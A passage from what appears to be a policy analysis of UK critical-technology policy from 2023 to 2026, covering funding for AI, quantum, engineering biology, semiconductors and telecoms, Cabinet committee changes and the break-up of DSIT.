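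The Technology Missions Fund is harder to judge. DSIT listed it among the "early wins" in the Framework itself, so publication cannot have prompted it, though ministers might have created it after choosing the technologies in private. The guidance for civil servants on using generative AI safely is the most likely to have resulted from the Framework, whose promise about language models it closely matches. But officials would probably have needed such guidance anyway once their staff could use chatbots at work.

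The list of critical technologies gave AI a regular place in the government's reporting on science and technology, and it may have helped DSIT argue for money in ways that were not made public. But the government would probably have made most of its large AI commitments without it.

### The money

The government reported investing £110 million in AI for 2023 to 2026 through the Technology Missions Fund, which UKRI runs. The money was for research on trustworthy AI, for uses in healthcare and high-emission industries, and for raising productivity in sectors that had adopted little AI. By March 2023 the government had set aside £250 million for missions in AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology. If the £110 million came from that sum, AI received 44% of it.

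The UK Government said it had announced over £1.5 billion for computing since March 2023, about fourteen times AI's share of the missions fund. The money was for an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and the AI Research Resource, a set of powerful computers for AI research. The report's timeline lists £900 million in March 2023 and £500 million in November. The first sum was to help pay for the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol and a new facility in Edinburgh, and the second was to expand the Research Resource. These add up to £1.4 billion, and the report does not itemise the rest.

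Labour won the general election of July 2024 before the Bristol and Edinburgh machines were finished. The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, survived and started work in July 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom the new government had asked to write an AI plan, wrote in the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that the UK still needed an exascale machine, and urged ministers to settle the matter as soon as possible. The Edinburgh project was therefore evidently not going ahead as planned.

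A year later, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), the UK Government's progress report on Clifford's plan, described an overall commitment of £2 billion to expand the UK's computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The government was backing a national supercomputer at Edinburgh with £750 million, had earmarked up to £250 million for cloud computing, and planned to increase the capacity of Cambridge's supercomputer sixfold.

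The government did not explain in either document how these sums relate to the earlier £1.5 billion. The Edinburgh money could be a revival of the old project or a new decision. The £500 million for the Research Resource does not appear again under that description. The Bristol machine is therefore the earlier commitment that most clearly survived, but the two documents do not show what share of the original total it represents. Adding the £2 billion to the £1.5 billion would probably count some money twice.

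### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

By then the Office for AI was no longer a separate unit. According to the UK Government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page, which gives no date, it became part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate. OSTS was also in DSIT, so the unit that had written the AI strategy and the unit meant to coordinate it were now in the same department.

The new government announced its own AI plan within weeks of the election. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), the government tied AI to its five national missions, which included economic growth, and promised to support "the growth of the AI sector". Clifford's plan followed on 13 January 2025, with 50 recommendations on three themes: building the foundations for AI, using it across the economy and developing it in the UK. He did not mention the Framework or the five critical technologies.

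Clifford's themes are close to those of 2021, but he wanted a more active state. He recommended a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that could invest directly in companies and help create "national champions" at the frontier of AI. He thought the market alone would not fund a new challenger to the leading firms. His proposal was much closer to picking winners than anything OSTS had proposed, and it carried more of the risk that sceptics had warned about.

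One part of the plan does resemble the thinking behind OSTS, although Clifford did not refer to own-collaborate-access. He divided the computing power the UK would need into "sovereign" capacity that the public sector owns or allocates, private data centres in the UK, and capacity abroad that the UK could use through agreements with allies. He added that the country did not need to own all of it. Computing power is easier to sort this way than AI as a whole because it is a single resource.

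Clifford also wanted the government to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute, partly because its tests of advanced models before release gave the UK influence abroad. By January 2026 the government had renamed it the AI Security Institute and given it £240 million. The institute had over 100 researchers and had tested 30 advanced models. Its work had continued after the change of government and after the Framework heading under which ministers once reported it was no longer used.

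The UK Government counted 38 of the 50 actions as met after one year and published a dashboard for tracking the rest. This is closer to the monitored plan McCosh described in 2022 than the AI Action Plan was, because each action has a number and a public status. But the count is the government's own, and an action can be met without achieving its purpose. The government credited its five AI Growth Zones, areas where it aims to speed up the building of data centres, with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. It said in the same report that it still had to take the zones "from designation to delivery", so much of that investment must have been expected, not spent.

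### A technology or a sector?

In its summary of a July 2024 roundtable it held, the Royal Academy of Engineering offered one explanation for AI's separate treatment, which was that AI was "now not just a critical technology but its own sector". The Academy defines a sector as an industry producing closely related goods or services, and notes that a technology can grow into one. A government might support a technology by paying for research and training, but when it supports a sector it is also concerned with companies' finance, customers and exports.

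The remark is a passing comment in a paragraph about robotics, and the review does little to support it. Its table on the 2023 list repeats text about robotics in the row for AI, so it gives no proper reason for choosing AI and no example of support for it. The word "now" is also questionable. The government had signed a *sector* deal for AI in 2018 and was collecting data on the size of the AI sector in 2022, so AI had been receiving this kind of support for years before it joined the list.

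Calling AI a sector also leaves out much of what the government wanted from it. Clifford devoted a section of his plan to the use of AI by hospitals, schools, government offices and ordinary businesses, most of which will never be part of an AI industry. The industrial strategy of June 2025 treated AI as a source of productivity for eight priority sectors. The Academy's paragraph allows for these uses because it also describes AI as a "cross cutting tool". Listing AI among five critical technologies could guide only a small part of the policy once AI was also an industry to grow, a tool for public services and a possible source of catastrophe, as well as a technology to research.

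## What happened to the list after 2023

AI would have had a strategy and a budget even without the list. Being on the list could matter more for the other four technologies, because the government promised each of them a plan and then, at different times, money.

### Plans and money

In its progress report of February 2024, the UK Government said it had published a plan for every critical technology. It accordingly renamed this part of the Framework from identifying the technologies to "developing and deploying" them. In 2023 it had published the National Quantum Strategy in March, the Wireless Infrastructure Strategy in April, the National Semiconductor Strategy in May and the National Vision for Engineering Biology in December. The plan for AI was its white paper. Telecommunications had the least finished plan. The wireless strategy set out aims for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks,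 but the government was still promising a vision for future telecommunications technologies within the next year.

The money came in separate announcements that covered different periods. In *Science and Technology Update*, her statement to Parliament when the Framework came out, technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced £250 million for "technology missions" in AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology. Semiconductors and telecommunications were also on the list but got none of this money. Larger pledges followed between March and December.

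| Technology | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum technologies | £2.5 billion | Ten years from 2024 | £250 million |
| Engineering biology | £2 billion | Ten years from December 2023 | £200 million |
| Semiconductors | Up to £1 billion | Ten years from May 2023 | Up to £100 million |
| Future telecommunications | Up to £100 million | To March 2025 | About £50 million, counting from March 2023 |

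AI is missing from the table because the government did not give it a ten-year total, although it had announced over £1.5 billion for computing.

The averages are only a rough guide. The government planned to spend up to £200 million on semiconductors in 2023–2025, leaving about four-fifths of the £1 billion for later. Telecommunications also had more funding available than its row shows, since the government separately awarded £88 million for more open mobile networks and offered up to £160 million for satellite communications. The ten-year pledges ran well past the research budget Donelan described, which ended in 2024–25, so later governments would have to find most of the money.

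### How much was new

The list did not raise the overall research budget. Before the Framework came out, the chancellor had already committed to increase public spending on research and development to £20 billion a year by 2024–25. Donelan said this money would be "geared towards delivering the framework", so choosing five technologies could move money between fields.

Quantum technologies would almost certainly have received a large sum without the list. The UK had been running a £1 billion national quantum programme since 2014, and officials must have been writing its successor strategy before the Framework appeared, because both came out in the same month. If the £1 billion covered roughly ten years, the new pledge was two and a half times as large, before adjusting for inflation. The list might explain some of that increase.

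It is harder to tell whether the list helped engineering biology. The field's £2 billion came nine months after the Framework, so the list may well have contributed, but the government's progress report included no figure for earlier spending to compare it with. The government was also still working out how to direct the money.

Worry about supplies probably explains both why semiconductors were on the list and why the government wrote a strategy for them. The government had never had a national semiconductor strategy before, so the billion pounds looks new. But it also described huge state-backed investments and export restrictions in other countries, and ministers would have felt that pressure even without the list.

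Telecommunications is the clearest sign that being on the list brought in money, though the sum was small. The Technology Missions Fund money of March 2023 did not cover telecommunications, but in October the government launched a £70 million telecommunications programme through the same fund, as a first instalment. 6G research would probably not have joined the fund if telecommunications had not been a critical technology. However, the wireless strategy had promised up to £150 million for 5G and 6G in April, so some of the money may already have been planned.

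### The annual review

DSIT promised in the Framework that the NSTC would review the list every year, with a "high bar" for major changes. The high bar was a sensible answer to the complaint that British governments keep changing their priorities. But it also makes it hard to check whether the reviews happen, because the list would usually stay the same either way.

The government reported on one review, in February 2024. It repeated the promise, said that GO-Science was scanning for emerging technologies, and announced that it was keeping all five technologies "at this stage". It did not say which other technologies it had considered, or whether the NSTC had discussed them. It said that robotics and advanced materials, which were not on the list, had an "enabling role" in making the five succeed.

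Labour published its own version of the Framework on 28 April 2025, nine months after winning the election. The UK government's *Science and Technology Framework* (2025) is much shorter than the original but keeps the ten strands, which it calls levers, and the same five technologies, though it renames future telecommunications "advanced connectivity technologies". The new ministers described the Framework as an "enduring, systems-level approach", and they kept a list they had not drawn up, whereas new ministers had dropped most earlier lists. But they left out the NSTC and the annual review. There is no known published review after February 2024.

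### The committee disappears

By then the NSTC no longer existed under that name. Labour first published its Cabinet committees in October 2024, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Committee List* (2024) lists a Science and Technology committee in its place, chaired by the prime minister. It had 13 members, including the ministers for defence, health, education, energy and transport. The environment secretary still did not have a permanent seat.

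That committee lasted about a year. In autumn 2025 the government replaced it with one on digital matters and technology, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Committee List* shows that by May 2026 the new committee had only four members: the prime minister, the chancellor, the prime minister's chief secretary and the technology secretary. The government had said the committee would also cover science and research, but its terms of reference mention only "digital transformation and technology". Four ministers can meet more easily than 13, and others could attend when needed, but most of the departments that OSTS had wanted to bind were no longer regular members.

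Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the committee. The Cabinet Office list of 10 September 2026 includes no committee for science or technology. Ministers can still make binding decisions about science and technology in the committees on national security, the economy or domestic affairs, but none of these has the job of choosing technologies. No known public record shows how often the NSTC's successors met, or that any of them reviewed the list.

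### From five critical technologies to six frontier ones

In June 2025, two months after Labour confirmed the five, DSIT published its *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* as part of the industrial strategy. The plan backed six "frontier technologies": the same five plus cyber security. DSIT chose them for having the "greatest growth potential" while also supporting the UK's security and sovereignty.

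In 2024 the government had treated cyber security as something to build into the five technologies, but it now saw the field as an industry to grow in its own right. The addition of cyber security does not seem to have come from the annual review, since the April Framework still had five technologies and the sector plan did not change that list. For a while the government therefore had two lists with different names and almost the same contents.

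In the sector plan, DSIT excluded frontier technologies related to clean energy, advanced manufacturing, defence and life sciences because those sectors had their own plans. Leaving out energy was easier to defend here than in the Framework, because the plan covered digital technologies while the Framework was a national list of critical ones. The narrower scope made the choice simpler, but it did not answer the question OSTS had faced of how to compare technologies across the whole economy.

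DSIT still used the Framework, but mostly for its levers, such as procurement, finance and regulation. The plan set commercial targets. By 2035 the UK should be among the top three places in the world to start and expand a technology company, and each £1 of targeted public research money in the sector should bring in £3 of private research investment.

A year later, on 10 June 2026, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) reported progress. The government had allocated nearly £4 billion of UKRI research money to the six technologies up to 2029/30:

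| Technology | UKRI funding to 2029/30 | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Over £1.5 billion | 39% |
| Quantum technologies | Over £1 billion | 26% |
| Engineering biology | £643 million | 17% |
| Advanced connectivity, semiconductors and cyber security together | £718 million | 19% |

These figures are not enough to judge whether the government was keeping its 2023 pledges, because they cover only UKRI, end several years before the ten-year commitments do, and combine two of the original five technologies with cyber security in a single row. If the allocation runs for four years, engineering biology gets about £161 million a year from UKRI. That is less than the average of £200 million a year in the earlier pledge, though other public bodies could make up the difference.

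Quantum technologies had done best of the four besides AI. Earlier in 2026 the government had announced a package of up to £2 billion, some of which may overlap with the UKRI money. Up to £1 billion of the quantum effort was for buying large-scale quantum computers in the early 2030s. In 2022 Vallance had complained that this kind of purchasing was missing. By now he was Lord Vallance, the science minister, and signed the foreword to the 2026 update. Promising to buy machines that do not yet exist at the required scale is risky, but it leaves companies to work out which design is best, as McCosh had wanted.

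The government also reported a new UK Semiconductors Centre in London, a plan for AI chips and a £500 million fund to invest in British AI companies. Most of this was spending or new institutions, and it was too early to see much effect on the economy.

### The end of DSIT

Burnham's government announced on 21 July 2026 that it would break up DSIT, less than three and a half years after Rishi Sunak created it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet published the next day, described how the department's work would be split among three departments. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute would go to the Cabinet Office. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, would go to the culture department. Science and innovation would go to the business department, which became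 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

The government argued that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy" but the basis of all industry, culture and public services, so they belonged in the departments responsible for those things. DBIST could support a new firm from early research to expansion, with closer links to public investors such as the British Business Bank. The government wanted AI, however, to be handled at the centre of government, where a new AI Taskforce and an adviser to the prime minister would drive the overall strategy.

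The five critical technologies therefore no longer have one home.

| Technology or task | Where it sits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Cabinet Office | July 2026 fact sheet |
| Advanced connectivity | Culture department | Fact sheet, which refers to telecoms |
| Quantum technologies | DBIST | DBIST's funding announcement of December 2026 |
| Engineering biology | Probably DBIST | DBIST took over science and innovation |
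| Semiconductors | Probably DBIST | DBIST took over innovation and emerging industries |
| Science and Technology Framework | DBIST | National Audit Office |
| OSTS's coordinating work | Unclear | The fact sheet does not mention OSTS |

The row on quantum technologies is based on the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation* (2026). On 5 December the department announced £140 million for eleven companies, the first phase of the quantum purchasing programme. The programme had started in March under DSIT and evidently continued after the break-up.

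The National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026) confirms that DBIST is responsible for the Framework and sponsors UKRI. This divides some responsibilities awkwardly between departments. The Cabinet Office writes the AI strategy, while DBIST oversees UKRI, which has over £1.5 billion to spend on AI research. The culture department is responsible for telecoms policy, but UKRI funds much of the research on future networks.

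OSTS's work has been divided between DBIST, which has the plan that came out of it, and the Cabinet Office, which has the strategy for AI, the most prominent technology on OSTS's list. OSTS's third task, serving a committee of ministers, ended because the committee no longer exists. The AI Taskforce resembles the original OSTS, but it covers only one technology and has no dedicated Cabinet committee to support it. Its closeness to the prime minister may make up for that as long as the prime minister takes an interest. OSTS had the same advantage in 2021 and lost it when Johnson left.

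### Arguments over the break-up

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, Heloise Dunlop called the decision a mistake. She admitted that DSIT had struggled at first for influence across government and that taking on digital services had caused it trouble. But she thought it had just got over the disruption of being set up, and that giving it more backing would have been a better answer to any weakness. She wrote that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and that this one mostly put responsibilities back where they had been before 2023.

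Her strongest point was that DSIT could consider AI together with other emerging technologies, digital infrastructure and the government's own computer systems. The new AI minister has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's team for building AI tools. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its use in public services, because the Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

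The government's case is better for science and innovation, because a department responsible for both research and business could help turn discoveries into companies. The National Audit Office saw the same opportunity, but warned that DBIST would have to set clear priorities, join different staff cultures and keep programmes running while it reorganised. In 2025–26 DSIT spent £15.5 billion, of which UKRI accounted for 64%, or about £9.9 billion. The old business department spent £2.7 billion, so it has taken on a research funder that spent more than three times as much as it did. Whether research gains from this or has to compete with steel, trade and compensation for Post Office workers will depend on how much attention ministers give it.

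MPs had trouble finding out where DSIT's teams would go. Tevye Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, reported for Civil Service World that Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, wrote to the three secretaries of state more than two weeks after the announcement. The press had published a list of the teams' destinations, but ministers had not confirmed it. Onwurah saw merit in spreading technology policy across government, but feared that it would fragment and lose priority. She asked for answers by 21 August. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), the ministers wrote to the committee on 8 September, and a week later it took evidence from six witnesses, including Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, and Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government.

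The break-up also changed who would scrutinise the Framework. Research Agenda reported that Onwurah's committee would lose its department and formally cover only GO-Science, as it had before 2023. A new business, innovation, science and trade committee would examine DBIST. The MPs who had followed the critical technologies most closely would therefore officially oversee the office that supplies the evidence for choosing them, but not the department responsible for the list.
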